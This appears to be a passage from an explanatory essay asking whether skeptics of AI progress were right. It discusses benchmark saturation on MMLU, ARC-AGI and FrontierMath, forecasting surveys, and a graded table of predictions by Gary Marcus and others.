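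Forecasts outside these contests erred in both directions. Machine-learning experts surveyed by the research project AI Impacts in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language. In a second survey, held in 2022 a few months before ChatGPT's release, experts thought AI would take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer simple factual questions better than an expert who could look things up. According to a 2023 assessment in Planned Obsolescence, models did both within months.

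### Whether the tests were easier than they looked

These surprises may have occurred because the tests were easier than they looked. A contest problem that is hard for most people may be easy for a computer trained on thousands like it. According to Semafor, Chollet told Fast Company in 2026 that existing benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, which a system trained on vast amounts of text acquires fairly easily. Marcus had made a related point to Musk in 2022. Common situations supply plenty of training data, so a system that handles them can seem nearly finished while still failing on rare ones.

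This can explain why a high score meant less than people thought, but it is not enough to explain why scores rose quickly. A test's flaws usually stay the same from year to year. Suppose that 30% of MMLU's questions contained a cue that every system could use. (The figure is invented.) If *a* is the share of the other questions that a system gets right, then

score = 0.30 + 0.70 × *a*.

GPT-3's score of 44% would imply a score of 20% on sound questions, and GPT-4's 86.4% would imply 81%. The published score rose by 42 points, but the score on sound questions would have risen by 61. A critic who discovered this flaw would be right that both scores were inflated, but wrong to conclude that progress had been slower than it looked.

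The calculation changes if later systems exploit a test's flaws better or have memorised more of the answers. That happened on some tests, including SWE-bench Verified, but it can't explain most of the progress, because systems also improved greatly on new and private problems.

Tests built to be harder generally haven't lasted longer, as they should have if easy tests were the main reason for fast progress. The first ARC lasted about five years before a system scored 75.7%. Its successor lasted 11 months before a system scored 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 was nearly saturated in six months. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months. The later tests came out when systems were already stronger and companies were spending far more, so the short time they lasted doesn't prove that they were easy or that ability is now rising ten times as fast. But it is strong evidence against the idea that better-designed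 puzzles and exams would show that progress had stalled.

Defenders of the skeptics can always say that these tests turned out to be easy too, but if a test counts as hard until a system passes it and easy afterwards, that explanation can't be proved wrong and can't predict anything. In 2025 remarks quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Chollet said people didn't appreciate "how simple ARC-AGI-1 was", and that passing it showed only that a system had more than zero ability to adapt. That may be true, but in 2019 he had hoped that a program that solved it at human level would be useful for a wide range of tasks.

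Skeptics have done better with the narrower claim that tasks with clear rules and checkable answers are easier for AI than open-ended work, even when people find those tasks harder. If they are right, tests based on real projects should stay difficult for longer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly, from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months, but most of the projects remain undone. At Epoch AI, human graders also rejected or revised everything the best models produced.

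Douglas Hofstadter was right in his warning about the Winograd Schema Challenge but wrong about the pace of AI progress. He had believed that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In an interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes, he said the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Knowing that a test can be passed without understanding doesn't help predict how soon systems will do other things that seem to require it.

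### Which predictions get graded

Marcus has a good record on predictions with short deadlines. In 2022 he told Musk that Tesla would not ship "level 5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere, in 2022 or 2023. In 2024, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he offered to bet against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Taylor's review contains two more of Marcus's forecasts.

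| Prediction | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no level 5 cars from Tesla | End of 2023 | Right |
| Marcus: no "human-superior AGI" | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus: no single system will solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet | End of 2025 | Right, according to Taylor |
| Vitor: image models will not manage three of the five prompts | June 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus: home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Hard to grade without a sales figure |
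| Chollet: systems will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Early 2027 | Too slow, if systems may keep their memory |
| Marcus: failures of compositionality will still be easy to find | End of 2027 | Open |

Marcus did get predictions right, but he was mostly betting against very optimistic people. A prediction that something extraordinary won't happen next year is usually right, whatever the long-term trend. Musk was an especially easy opponent. In January 2026 he moved his date for AI smarter than any human to the end of 2026 or 2027.

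Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 that were made between 2023 and 2025. One, by Marcus, was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were more or less false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, including one by Brundage, who thought dangerous capabilities would probably arrive that year. This seems to contradict the results of the forecasting contest, in which people greatly underestimated AI.

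How the predictions were chosen probably explains much of the difference. Taylor picked ones she had come across, and she notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI. People who expect an ordinary year have little reason to announce it. Contest organisers asked everyone the same question, so their results are better evidence of what informed people expected, though MATH and MMLU are only two tests, and scores on both happened to rise very quickly.

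Skeptics can also make their claims easy to check by betting on specific outcomes with deadlines. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU. By February 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market gave them an 8% chance of winning.

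Vaguer predictions are harder to disprove. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (made-up facts) and reasoning, and that this still seemed true. Another reader replied that models could now handle all the examples Marcus had once used to show that GPT-2 couldn't reason. Both could be right, because Marcus hadn't said what error rate would count as solving the problem, and because no leading developer now relies on scaling alone.

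Marcus also claimed vindication from Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, which represent things and rules explicitly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed the compact notes Astra wrote on each game's rules. He was right that such models are useful. But in 2018 he had also expected that human-like flexibility would require entirely different tools alongside deep learning, and Astra appears to have written these notes without a separate symbolic system.
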